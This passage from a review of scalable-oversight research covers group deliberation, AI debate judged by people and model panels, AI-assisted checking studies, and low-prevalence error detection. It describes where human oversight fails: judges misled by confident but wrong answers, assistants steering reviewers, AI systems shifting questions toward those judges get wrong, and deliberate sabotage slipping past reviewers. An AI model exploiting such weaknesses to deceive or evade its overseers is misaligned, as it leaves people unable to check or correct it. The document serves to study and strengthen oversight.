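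The students with the right answer didn't win just by sounding sure, since in four of the eleven groups somebody with a wrong answer was more confident. In another experiment, people solved short mathematical problems and then read one written argument for a different answer. People who were wrong switched in 18 of 40 cases after reading a correct argument, while people who were right switched in none of 35 cases after reading an incorrect one. However, ordinary participants wrote the arguments to explain their own answers, and a debater trained to defend wrong answers would probably write more convincing ones.

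Confidence has mattered more in other studies. Trouche and colleagues describe a 1997 experiment by Zarnoth and Sniezek in which pairs solved easy mathematical problems. All 24 pairs whose more confident partner was right adopted that partner's answer, but so did 7 of the 12 pairs whose more confident partner was wrong. In another study, people who were the only ones in their group with the right answer sometimes kept quiet because they weren't sure of it. Trouche and colleagues suggest that some correct answers in multiple-choice studies are guesses, so the people who gave them have no argument to offer.

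Groups can also improve by finding out which of their ideas fail. *Correct Me if I'm Wrong* (2018) used a task about how far emissions must fall to stabilize carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, which people usually underestimate. Ten minutes of discussion among four people significantly raised the success rate, but ten minutes of thinking alone or talking in pairs did not. The groups did better partly because they were more likely to include somebody who knew the answer, but also because their members had many different wrong strategies and showed one another why these didn't work.

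Discussion may not expose a mistake that everyone finds attractive. Massolo and colleagues asked 239 Argentinian students whether conclusions followed logically from premises. In one example, the premises were that no writer is an actress and that some famous women are actresses, and the conclusion was that some writers are not famous women. This conclusion sounds true but doesn't follow, since the premises allow every writer to be a famous woman. Groups did better than individuals overall, but on arguments of this type groups were right about 50% of the time and individuals 61%.

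That difference may be less reliable than it looks, because the researchers analyzed 120 group members as if each had answered independently. In their second study, groups again did slightly worse on these arguments, but the difference was not significant. Discussion at least did not correct the error, even though each problem had a provable answer. To correct such an error, a group needs someone who can show why the right answer is right, and the other members must be able to follow the explanation. A panel of laypeople checking one step of a technical argument may not include such a person.

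### Following the more confident person

When nobody can prove the answer, people can still tell one another how sure they are. Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010), in *Optimally interacting minds*, tested pairs on a visual task. Both partners saw two brief displays, and each decided alone which one contained a patch with slightly higher contrast than the rest. If they disagreed, they talked until they reached a joint decision. When the partners were about equally good at the task, the pair was more accurate than its better member alone.

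The results fitted a model in which partners share only their confidence. Let s<sub>1</sub> and s<sub>2</sub> measure how sensitive each person is to differences in contrast. The pair's sensitivity is then

s<sub>pair</sub> = (s<sub>1</sub> + s<sub>2</sub>) / √2.

In this model, when two people disagree, they adopt the more confident partner's answer. Two people with a sensitivity of 1 reach about 1.41 together. If one has a sensitivity of 1 and the other 0.3, the pair reaches only 0.92, which is worse than the better partner alone, because the weaker partner is too often confident and wrong. Pairs do worse than their better member when the weaker partner has less than about 41% of the stronger one's sensitivity. Bahrami and colleagues tested this prediction by secretly adding noise to one person's display, and most pairs with such unequal abilities did worse than their better member.

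Two more experiments tested whether the pairs needed discussion and feedback. When partners could exchange only their choices, they did no better than the better partner alone, even though they learned the right answer after every trial. When they could talk but never learned the right answer, they still outperformed the better partner. This is encouraging for oversight, where judges may never find out whether they were right. But each experiment had only 11 to 15 pairs, and noticing a faint pattern is very different from judging an argument.

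Confidence is also a poor guide on questions that most people get wrong. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, tested people individually, then paired them and always took the answer of whichever partner had been more confident. In one study, participants compared the lengths of irregular lines or the areas of shapes, and Koriat deliberately included many comparisons that most people misjudge.

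| Accuracy | Better member of each pair | More confident answer | Less confident answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint patch | 67.8% | 69.9% | 64.9% |
| Lines and shapes, most people right | 82.5% | 85.9% | 79.2% |
| Lines and shapes, most people wrong | 26.6% | 19.9% | 31.9% |

Koriat's explanation is that people answer from the clues that come to mind, most of which are common knowledge, and feel sure when those clues agree. Confidence therefore follows popular opinion instead of the truth. When two people disagree, the more confident one is probably right if the question is whether Norway's capital is Oslo or Copenhagen, but probably wrong if it is whether Australia's capital is Canberra or Sydney, because the popular answer, Sydney, is wrong.

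On ordinary questions, following the more confident judge makes sense because most people are right about most of them. But an AI system trained to win approval may shift the questions toward those in the table's last row, and observers could not detect the shift from the judges' confidence. Koriat's pairs never spoke to each other, so they could not correct the mistake. However, *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* (2026) reports that pairs keep relying on confidence even when it misleads them.

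Working together may also lower the quality of the opinions that people bring to the discussion. In *Group Augmentation in Realistic Visual-Search Decisions via a Hybrid Brain-Computer Interface* (2017), people who searched images alone made errors on 18.5% and 22.6% of trials in two experiments. In a third experiment, people worked in pairs, and their first answers, given before they had communicated about the image, were wrong on 33.7% of trials. Other differences between the experiments may explain the gap, but people may also try less hard when somebody else is working on the same problem.

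### Many small discussions

Discussion makes people's opinions more alike, so it might destroy the independence that makes pooling their answers useful. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, tested this on 5,180 people at a public event. A speaker asked eight questions with numerical answers, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, and everyone wrote down their estimates. People then formed groups of five and discussed four of the questions, with one minute to agree on each answer. Finally, each person answered all eight questions again on their own.

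The average of four groups' answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 individuals' first estimates. On questions that people hadn't discussed, averages improved by less than 3% on the second try, so the gain did not come from having a second try. Seven simple formulas, including taking the median and following the most confident member, could not reproduce the groups' accuracy. In a smaller laboratory version, participants said they had mainly shared arguments and reasoned together.

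Averaging the groups' answers was more accurate than averaging the same people's first estimates only when at least three groups were combined. Discussion brought members of a group closer together but moved the groups further apart, and some of the groups' errors then canceled out in the average. The best method was to average one person's revised estimate from each of several groups. With five such people, this average was more accurate than the average of the entire crowd's first estimates. On average, the method had 26% less error than taking the same number of people from fewer groups.

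An oversight scheme could copy this by running several small panels that have no contact with one another. In the experiment, though, groups discussed only four questions, all with numerical answers. Averaging a guess that is too high with one that is too low can give a nearly right answer, but averaging doesn't help when two panels reach opposite verdicts on whether a proof is valid.

The groups moved apart partly because of group polarization, the tendency of a group to settle on a more extreme position than its average member held beforehand. This does little harm if groups move in different directions, but like-minded groups may all move the same way. Deliberative polls guard against polarization by having a random sample of citizens read balanced briefing material, talk in small groups with a moderator, question experts, and then answer a survey in private. A panel of judges could easily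 adopt a moderator and private final verdicts, but finding people who don't share assumptions is harder if all the judges come from one profession or company.

### Four months of argument

Some questions have answers that nobody can check in time. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 people made predictions about threats to humanity's survival. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes two groups of participants, experts on such risks and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate short-term predictions. The tournament had four stages over about four months. According to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants had incentives to predict accurately and to write explanations that improved other people's predictions.

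The two sides hardly moved toward each other. According to a machine-written summary on Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* page, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, with "minimal belief convergence". These participants had far more time than the students with the marriage puzzle and good reason to persuade one another. But no expert could demonstrate the answer the way a student could show what followed if Linda was married.

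In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), the institute checked 38 shorter-term questions whose answers were known by mid-2025 and found that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall. The institute reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* that both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more so. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to AI advances that then happened, and the experts had given 24.6%. The experts' better record on AI benchmarks is some reason to trust them more about AI, but it doesn't show which group is right about extinction.

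Despite the tournament's results, discussion may still help in some cases where proof is impossible. *Thinking together* (2026) lists studies in which group discussion improved lie detection, medical diagnosis and forecasts of political and economic events. In such cases people can still pool facts or point out a mistake. Many questions in AI oversight fall between a logic puzzle and a prediction for 2100. They have a correct answer, but the judges can't look it up and depend on what AI systems tell them.

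### Judging AI debates alone and in groups

Carro and colleagues tested people on questions of this kind. For each of ten scientific and technical subjects, they wrote a true and a false general statement, for example that people have or haven't built aircraft that fly reliably at or above the speed of sound. They then wrote ten pairs of more specific statements for each subject. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which limited an existing market. The false one was that the government had paid for exploratory research and then concluded that such flights weren't viable.

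Each participant first chose between the general statements, and the researchers used these choices to group people by whether their belief about the subject was true or false. To keep the groups roughly equal, they randomly removed responses from any group that was too large. The grouping let them see whether a debate corrected people who started with a false belief and whether it misled those who started with a true one. The method was imperfect because people's general beliefs matched their answers to the specific question only 67% of the time.

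Participants then chose between the specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Most read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each limited to 100 words per turn. Others questioned a single Claude adviser assigned to either the true or the false statement. Afterwards they answered again. One group answered a new question on the same subject, to test whether what they had learned carried over. Two other groups gave their verdicts on the debate and then joined an online discussion, either with other people or with two language models.

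| Procedure | Number | Right before | Right after debate or adviser | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% | – |
| Debate, then discussion with people | 127 people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two models | 105 people | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
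| Majority vote | 72 groups of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Confidence-weighted vote | the same 72 groups | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |

(The five sets of people add up to 493, slightly fewer than the 507 that Carro and colleagues give as the total.)

The improvement after a debate was statistically significant in the group of 92. Of the 54 people who started out wrong, 19 switched to the right answer, while only 4 of the 38 who started out right switched to the wrong one. The single adviser did not improve accuracy, since 16 of the 39 people who started out wrong switched, but so did 18 of the 41 who started out right. The average confidence of these 80 people rose from 57 to 73.

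The people who read a debate gave 53 correct final verdicts out of 92. The 95% confidence interval for their accuracy runs from about 47% to 67%, so they may have done no better than chance. Guessing at random would produce at least 53 correct verdicts about 9% of the time. Their final accuracy was 9 percentage points higher than that of the people who talked to an adviser, but the interval for that difference runs from 6 points lower to 24 points higher. The two groups also differed at the start, when 60% of the adviser group had a true general belief, compared with 51% of the debate group.

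The people who later joined discussions had also judged a debate alone first. Adding them to the group of 92 gives 324 people, whose accuracy rose from 48% to 59%. The interval for the 59% is about 53% to 64%, so debate probably leaves people better than chance on these questions, though not by much. Some of the questions are debatable, and no outside experts checked the statements. For example, one pair counts it as true that 3D printing has made it possible to produce human organs, which depends on what counts as an organ.

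People with false general beliefs gained most from debate. In the group of 92, their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, though more than half of them were still wrong afterwards. The accuracy of people with true beliefs rose from 62% to 70%. Neither subgroup was large enough to show that its change was more than chance.

### Votes, discussion and confidence

Carro and colleagues put people who had judged the same debate into groups of three, whose members never met, and counted their individual verdicts as votes. The majority was right in 31 of the 72 groups before the debate and in 45 afterwards, a rise of 19 percentage points. That rise overstates the benefit of voting, because a majority vote magnifies the members' errors before the debate as well as their successes afterwards. After the debate, the majority was right 62.5% of the time, only a few points above the 59% for individuals.

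Weighting votes by confidence made 47 groups correct instead of 45, too small a difference to show that it is the better rule. A wrong majority was still hard to overcome. After the debate, the ordinary vote was right in 42% of the 36 groups where most members had a false general belief, compared with 83% of the 36 where most had a true one.

Discussion with other people did not make participants more accurate overall. Groups of two to four talked for three to ten minutes, with a researcher as neutral coordinator. Afterwards, six people had switched to the right answer and seven had abandoned it, but average confidence had risen from 66 to 71. Carro and colleagues compare this to the effect of the single adviser, who also made people more confident without making them more accurate.

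These discussions lacked what had helped the students with the logic puzzles. Everyone had read the same debate and agreed not to look anything up, so a person who correctly believed that the United States had banned supersonic flights had no new evidence to show the others and could only repeat an argument they had already read. The discussions might have helped if different members had seen different evidence, or if someone could have checked a disputed claim.

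Confidence was more useful for deciding which verdicts to trust. Carro and colleagues pooled the verdicts of people who only judged a debate with the pre-discussion verdicts of people who went on to discuss it with others. Of these verdicts, 61% were right. The figure was 74% for verdicts with a confidence of at least 75, and 75% for those with at least 85, which made up 28% of all the verdicts.

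That is only about 60 verdicts, so the interval around 75% runs from roughly 63% to 84%. About 56% of the discarded verdicts were right, and a developer would need another way to settle those cases. Confidence also predicted accuracy less well than in Khan and colleagues' trial, where 94% of verdicts above the same threshold of 75 were right. However, judges in that trial could rely on verified quotes.

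AISI suggests that developers could use confidence in training by giving less weight either to choices a rater was unsure about or to raters whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. Identifying those raters requires some questions with known answers. Both methods could reward an AI system for making its judges feel certain. The single adviser raised confidence by 16 points while accuracy fell slightly, so a filter that works on debates could fail badly on one-sided persuasion.

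### Panels of model judges

Carro and colleagues repeated the experiment with language models as judges, all older or weaker than the debaters. Most of the larger models were usually right even before reading a debate. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy was 85% before and 79% after, though the drop could be due to chance. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%. The order of the arguments strongly affected some small models' answers. Llama-3.1-8B was right 83% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42% when it came second.

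To create judges who started out wrong, the researchers instructed models to hold the false general belief. People with false beliefs had often changed their minds after a debate, but Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate, falling from 13% to 8%. Some other models did correct themselves, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which rose from 4% to 20%. When Claude Sonnet 4 was given the true belief, its accuracy rose slightly, from 91% to 93%. The researchers told judges both to keep to an assigned viewpoint and to revise it if they met strong reasons, so a model that refused to change its answer may have been following the first instruction.

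Discussion instead encouraged conformity in these models. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who disagreed with the other two after the debate changed its answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 54% and 5%. Requiring consensus lowered the panels' overall accuracy from 49% to 44%. In panels where most judges had the true belief, accuracy fell from 93% to 82%.

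In these panels of identical models, judges in the minority gave up correct answers somewhat more often than wrong ones, although the difference could be due to chance. Panels that mixed several models and assigned them different personal backgrounds did better. With seven members, their accuracy rose from 58% to 64% during discussion, while the accuracy of panels made up of seven copies of one model fell slightly. Carro and colleagues changed the models and the backgrounds together, so they can't say which change helped. Increasing a panel from three to seven members didn't clearly change its final accuracy.

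Confidence was also a worse guide to correctness for models. When Claude Sonnet 4 had the false belief, it was usually less confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones, because the wrong ones fitted the belief. Keeping only the most confident verdicts would have removed many of the correct ones, which were already few. Koriat found the same reversal in people on questions that most of them got wrong.

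People changed their minds too rarely in the human discussions to show whether they conform in the same way. The researchers also chose the statements that the debaters argued for, and nobody had trained the debaters to look for claims that a whole panel would get wrong. Carro and colleagues therefore measured how groups do on typical questions, but a developer would also need to know how they do on the questions that trained debaters steer them toward.

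## Checking an AI's work with an AI's help

A judge who can't settle a question alone could consult an AI assistant instead of other people. The assistant reads faster and can often supply facts she doesn't know. But it may be a copy of the system whose work she is checking, or a similar model trained on much of the same text, so it may make the same mistakes. If she follows its advice when she is unsure, she will approve wrong answers whenever it makes the same error.

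### An early success and a possible reason for it

The first results were promising. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) used a design called sandwiching, which needs a task that a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Ordinary people try to get correct answers from the model without help from the experts. Researchers then check those answers against the experts' judgment or an answer key.

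One task used MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to professional level. The other used the long stories from the debate trials and allowed five minutes per question, which was too short to read a whole story. Participants could ask a chatbot anything, and knew it was unreliable. They were about 10 percentage points more accurate than the chatbot alone, and up to 36 points more accurate than they were without it.

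This experiment is now mainly of historical interest. The chatbot dates from 2022, and the results come from only eight people, who each answered 100 questions. Bowman and colleagues had recruited ten, but they left out one person per task who, without help, did much better than the others, because the design requires people who know less than the model.

People using a chatbot can score higher than the chatbot alone without being able to judge its answers. Suppose the chatbot is right 65% of the time, and a participant already knows the answers to 30 of 100 questions. If she answers those herself and copies the chatbot on the other 70, she gets 30 + 0.65 × 70, or about 75, right. She beats the chatbot by about 10 points without catching any errors on questions she couldn't already answer. The gain disappears once the chatbot correctly answers every question she can answer herself.

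Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) found signs of this strategy when they reanalyzed the 2022 data in *Confirmation bias*. On the exam questions, participants who answered correctly had sent the chatbot an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. In a second set of data from the same researchers, the figures were 3.6 and 5.8. Longer conversations went with worse answers, the opposite of what we would expect if close questioning had exposed the chatbot's mistakes.

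The evidence is indirect, because people also ask more about hard questions, which they are more likely to get wrong anyway. The stories showed no such pattern, so the explanation may apply only to the exam questions. Recchia and colleagues conclude that knowledge the model lacked "likely contributed" to the earlier success.

### Two attempts to repeat it

They then ran two experiments on topics that few participants knew anything about: contract law, the law of evidence, medicine, and Lojban, an invented language. Every question had two possible answers. The AI's own answer was right 75% of the time, and participants knew it was usually but not always right.

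In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each. They gave a first guess, talked to GPT-3.5 for as long as they wanted, and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still significantly below the model's 75%, so they would have done better by copying its answers.

Half of these people had first read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer. Their overall accuracy was 73%, not significantly higher than the others' 69%. But they shifted less toward the model's answer, and they were more accurate on the questions the model got wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned that last comparison, so it needs repeating. The result fits earlier evidence that people trust wrong answers less when an explanation gives points on both sides.

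Each participant had one question that the model got wrong, and 72 of the 192 participants answered it correctly. In 20 of these cases, the model had supported the right answer at some point in the conversation. In 40, participants had caught the model contradicting itself or had worked out the answer from several replies. This shows that questioning a model can help people reach the right answer when the model is wrong, but a newer model that is consistently wrong, or that deceives people competently, would rarely contradict itself.

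The second experiment gave people more time and better sources. 106 freelancers each researched 48 questions online, spending about 20 minutes on each question. They saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning before they started, and were not allowed to use other AI systems. Half of them also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to help them check its answer. For a question about translating "I could do nothing but cry" into Lojban, the list included finding out what two similar-looking verbs meant.

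People with the list were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%. Both groups scored below the 75% they would have got by copying GPT-4's answers, without doing some 16 hours of research. Experts thought only about 40% of the list's suggestions were likely to help a layperson, which may be why it didn't improve accuracy.

The research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when that answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor information that supports existing beliefs. A wrong answer usually comes with several true statements, and people who confirm a few of them may feel they have confirmed the answer.

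Ten other people did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answers. They were right 73% of the time on average, but their scores varied far more than those of the 106 people who had seen the answers. The best two scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the larger group, and the worst two scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the AI's answer may have helped weak researchers and hindered strong ones. The group of ten was too small to establish this and wasn't randomly assigned, but anyone designing an oversight scheme that selects judges for skill would have good reason to test it.

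It may be hard to hide the system's answer from the judge. Someone assessing whether a model is safe to release can guess that the model's answer will be that it is safe, and may start from that answer without having read it.

### Accuracy where the model is wrong

The largest study of assisted judges so far is by Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions from eight datasets related to AI safety. Some questions asked whether a chatbot's last message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, or whether an AI agent's actions were suspicious. Others were about facts, cultural knowledge, reasoning puzzles, fair treatment of different groups, or which of two replies a user had preferred.

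Three people answered each question alone, three answered it with one kind of AI help, and three with another. The researchers took the most common answer in each group of three. In the first kind of help, Claude Sonnet 4.6 listed up to three possible answers in random order, with a short reason for each, without marking the most likely one. In the second, Gemini 3 Flash split the question into subtasks. The researchers adapted both methods from the 2026 trial by Xu and colleagues.

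Overall, help made little difference. People were right on 62.5% of questions alone, 61.7% with the list of answers, and 64.5% with the subtasks. The picture changes if the questions are divided by whether the model, answering by itself, was right. Let a be the model's accuracy, q<sub>1</sub> people's accuracy on the questions it got right, and q<sub>0</sub> their accuracy on those it got wrong. People's overall accuracy is then

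a × q<sub>1</sub> + (1 − a) × q<sub>0</sub>.

| People's accuracy | Where the model was right (q<sub>1</sub>) | Where it was wrong (q<sub>0</sub>) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, questions divided by Sonnet's answers | 76% | 37% | 62.5% |
| With possible answers from Sonnet | 84% | 21% | 61.7% |
| Alone, questions divided by Gemini's answers | 78% | 36% | 62.5% |
| With subtasks from Gemini | 89% | 22% | 64.5% |

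Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the questions, or 653 in every 1,000. People working alone got 498 of those 653 right, and 127 of the 347 that Sonnet got wrong, for a total of 625. With Sonnet's suggestions, they got 546 of the 653 and 71 of the 347 right, or 617 in total. They gained 48 correct verdicts where Sonnet was right and lost 56 where it was wrong, so the total fell by only 8.

More correct verdicts on the questions Sonnet got right save time and money, because people reject less good work. But the change on the questions Sonnet got wrong matters more for oversight, because only those contain errors to catch. The number of these that people also got wrong rose from 220 to 276, an increase of about a quarter that someone looking only at the average would miss.

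As models improve, the average becomes less sensitive to how often people catch errors. Sonnet is right almost twice as often as it is wrong, so a one-point gain in q<sub>1</sub> offsets a loss of nearly two points in q<sub>0</sub>. If a model were right 95% of the time, the same gain would offset a loss of 19 points. If people went from catching 37% of that model's errors to catching none, their overall accuracy would drop by less than two points.

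Safety questions showed the same pattern. When people judged detailed plans for a household robot, AI help raised their accuracy on safe plans but lowered it on unsafe ones, from 89.7% without help to 81.2% with Sonnet's suggestions and 84.9% with Gemini's subtasks.

### What the comparison can't establish

Shi and colleagues ran the three conditions as separate studies and have no record of assigning people to them at random, so the difference between conditions might come partly from who was in each group and not only from the help they got. The groups also differed in size. On the robot questions, 11 people worked unassisted and 43 worked with subtasks.

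A difference in ability alone probably doesn't explain the main result, though. More able people should do better both where the model is right and where it is wrong. With both kinds of help, people did better where the model was right but worse where it was wrong, as they would if they were following the model. The size of the effect remains uncertain, and a randomized trial could measure it better.

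Small errors in handling the data can also distort a comparison like this. Shi and colleagues found and corrected two. The unassisted condition at first included older ratings, which gave one dataset about seven votes per question instead of three. Larger groups vote more accurately, so help looked worse than it was. On another dataset, the program that read people's answers discarded 26% of the unassisted ratings because of their format, but almost none of the ratings from people with subtasks, and this accounted for most of the apparent benefit of subtasks there.

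### Why the right alternative didn't help

When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another answer on its list was right, only 11% of the people who picked from the list chose the right answer on the deception questions, and 16% did on the questions about users' preferences. The list should have made it easier to notice that the top answer was wrong.

In one conversation, a user asked which statement about eating disorders matched "my demographic trend". The chatbot picked "statistically less likely", which assumed that the user was male. When then asked directly about the user's gender, it said it had no information. The dataset labels this reply deceptive, and all three people working alone agreed. Sonnet's list included the opposite reading, that the reply was truthful, and also mentioned that the earlier answer had implied a gender. Two of the three people who saw the list judged the reply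 to be honest. The researchers picked this example because help had such a large effect, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

People and models make different mistakes. On the questions that Shi and colleagues set aside for testing, the correlation between people's correct answers and a model's was about 0.41, while the correlation between the two models, Sonnet and Gemini, was 0.60. People were slightly less accurate than Gemini overall, but on seven of the eight datasets they were right about more of Sonnet's mistakes, so replacing the human judge with Gemini would have caught fewer of Sonnet's errors on those datasets.

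A perfect rule for choosing between Sonnet's answer and that of people working alone would have been right 78% of the time. The researchers tried many practical rules, most based on how confident each side was, across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of help. Even the best rule for each combination scored, on average, 0.3 points lower than using the better source alone. One reason is that a model can look certain because it gives the same wrong answer every time. On unsafe robot tasks, a rule based on consistency kept wrong answers that Sonnet gave every time in 39 cases where people were right.

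### Sending people only the uncertain parts

The subtask method was meant to use people where the model needed help. Gemini split each question into parts and answered each part several times. If its answers to a part mostly agreed, it filled in a suggested answer that the person could edit. If they didn't, it left the part blank for the person to answer. It then either split the unresolved parts further or combined everything into a final answer for the person to review.

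On the questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts. In 86.5% of sessions it left nothing blank, so the person only reviewed its work. The questions were difficult, and Gemini got about a third of them wrong. Its repeated answers agreed with each other far more often than they were correct. A method that asks for human input only where a model's repeated answers differ therefore gives people the least to do on the model's most consistent mistakes.

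When an AI fills in the subtasks, it can also steer the person, much as the choice of excerpts can steer a context-limited judge. In one case, people had to say which of two replies a user had preferred. The user worried that writing for streaming services was changing the art. One of Gemini's subtasks was to identify which reply offered "a more empathetic and detailed validation" of this worry, and Gemini named the second. Choosing on that basis assumes the user wanted validation, but the user had preferred the first reply, which engaged with the actual point. Three people working alone chose the first reply and three people with subtasks chose the second, although those with subtasks generally took longer.

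Splitting a question into parts can even hide a correct answer. One question asked for a Danish film director born exactly 24 years after a certain kind of Danish musician and 60 years after a Danish film producer. Gemini's final answer, Nicolas Winding Refn, was right, but the method showed people only the parts, not this answer. Three people each started from a different filled-in fact about early film producers, and each named a different wrong director. One of the three people working without help found the right director.

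### Doctors with a failing assistant

Professional training might protect people from bad advice. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this by making an AI assistant's advice gradually worse. Their 48 participants, whom they describe as physicians, included 18 final-year medical students. Each participant listened to 40 recorded heart sounds, saw them displayed as graphs, and classified them as normal or abnormal. The participants had read that the AI was 96% accurate, but the researchers had written its recommendations themselves. These were right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

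With this help, the participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block they did worse than the AI because they rejected some good advice. In the last block, where every recommendation was wrong, they agreed with the AI on 42% of recordings. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked specifically about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed.

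Half the participants had to classify each recording themselves before they saw the AI's recommendation, and could then revise their verdict. This technique, called cognitive forcing, is meant to make people think about the evidence before the advice can influence them. It did not help. In the last block, participants who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. With 24 people in each group, the difference in that block alone could be due to chance, so the trial is only weak evidence that judging first does harm. But Shi and colleagues had suggested judging first as a possible remedy a month earlier, and this result makes it less promising.

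The accuracy of the participants' first verdicts, which they gave without the AI's help, did not change significantly from block to block. But their confidence in these verdicts fell as the AI got worse, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants who kept disagreeing with a system they believed to be 96% accurate started to doubt themselves instead of the system. The people in both of Recchia and colleagues' experiments had also given an opinion before they saw the AI's answer, and it didn't protect them either. Those people knew little about the subject, whereas Schlicker and colleagues' participants often had the right answer and gave it up.

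In the last block of the experiment, the researchers paired each sound with the graph of a different recording, as an extra sign that the system was broken. They can't say how much the mismatch contributed to the poor results. It probably isn't the whole explanation, because participants saw the same mismatched material when they judged first, and those verdicts were about as accurate as before. Real malfunctions may be harder to spot than a system that is wrong every time. Doctors in a clinic are busier, but they have information about the patient that the participants didn't have.

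### When help does help

AI help has improved results in some settings. Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* cites an analysis of 43 clinical trials that found doctors detect more polyps during a colonoscopy when an AI system assists them. The system points to a place on the screen, and the doctor decides whether it shows a polyp. This helps because doctors can usually recognize a polyp once it is pointed out, even if they might not have noticed it themselves.

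In Shi and colleagues' study, both kinds of help raised people's accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when groups should be treated differently, which came from legislation and medical sources. On the 58 of these questions in the test set, people were right 38% of the time alone, 69% with Sonnet's suggestions and 72% with Gemini's subtasks. But Sonnet alone was right 84% of the time and Gemini alone 72%, so people did no better with a model's help than that model did alone. Such help is very useful to someone who wants the right answer, but a judge who is no more accurate than the model is no use to a developer who wants to check it.

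Recchia and colleagues describe a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments on other tasks. On average, people working with an AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination did better than both when the people were more accurate than the AI, and usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. The studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no clear effect on average. Oversight schemes are designed for the unfavorable case, in which the AI is the better of the two.

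The form of the help also matters. According to Shi and colleagues, an earlier study by Jain and colleagues found that people relied on AI more appropriately when they received search results and evidence without the model's verdict, so they could reach their own conclusions. Withholding the verdict prevents people from deferring to it, but the evidence selected for them can still mislead them, as the quotes from the film reviews did.

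### When faults are rare

In these experiments, the AI was wrong on a quarter of Recchia and colleagues' questions and about a third of Shi and colleagues'. A system in ordinary use may make far fewer mistakes, and people are worse at finding things that rarely appear.

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues ran a simulated baggage check in 2005. People missed four times as large a share of the targets when the share of bags containing one fell from 50% to 1%, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. This happens partly because people who almost always answer "no" start to do so too quickly. Trained radiologists and airport security officers are affected too, and their targets are rare in practice. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers for every 1,000 women screened in North America. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*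 adds that drivers are less likely to notice road hazards when these become rare.

Suppose a developer tests reviewers on AI-written code, half of which contains a planted fault, and they miss 20% of the faults. The same reviewers then check 10,000 real pieces of code, of which 100 are faulty. At the miss rate from the test, they would miss 20 faults. If the rate rose fourfold, as it did with the baggage, they would miss 80. That is still far fewer than the 1,000 they would miss at the test rate if half of the pieces were faulty, so a more reliable AI remains safer in this respect. But the test would have led the developer to badly overestimate the reviewers. At the higher miss rate, if one of the 100 faults were deliberate sabotage, the reviewers would probably miss it.

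The increase in misses will probably not be exactly the same outside visual search. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* did not find that people missed more when targets were rare, even among novices, possibly because its task was fairly easy. Reading an argument or a program also takes longer than glancing at a bag, so an automatic "no" is less likely. But a judge whose assistant is nearly always right will rarely see an error, much as a baggage screener rarely sees a dangerous bag.

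The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, which included slowing people down and having two people search together. The only one that helped people find more of the rare targets was adding short bursts in which targets were common and people were told whether they had been right. An oversight scheme could copy this by regularly giving judges batches of work with planted faults, then telling them which ones they missed. But in the experiment, the bursts also led to more false alarms. The planted faults would also have to resemble real ones, and developers can plant only the kinds of fault they already know about.

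## How single errors add up in a whole scheme

An oversight scheme combines many human verdicts into one. The combined verdict can be far more or far less reliable than a single judge's, depending on the rule for combining them and on whether judges make the same mistakes.

### Twenty steps and five judges

Suppose an argument has twenty steps, and a judge has a 95% chance of being right about each one, independently of the others. The chance that all twenty verdicts are right is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 36%. To have a 90% chance of getting every step right, the judge would need about a 99.5% chance on each one.

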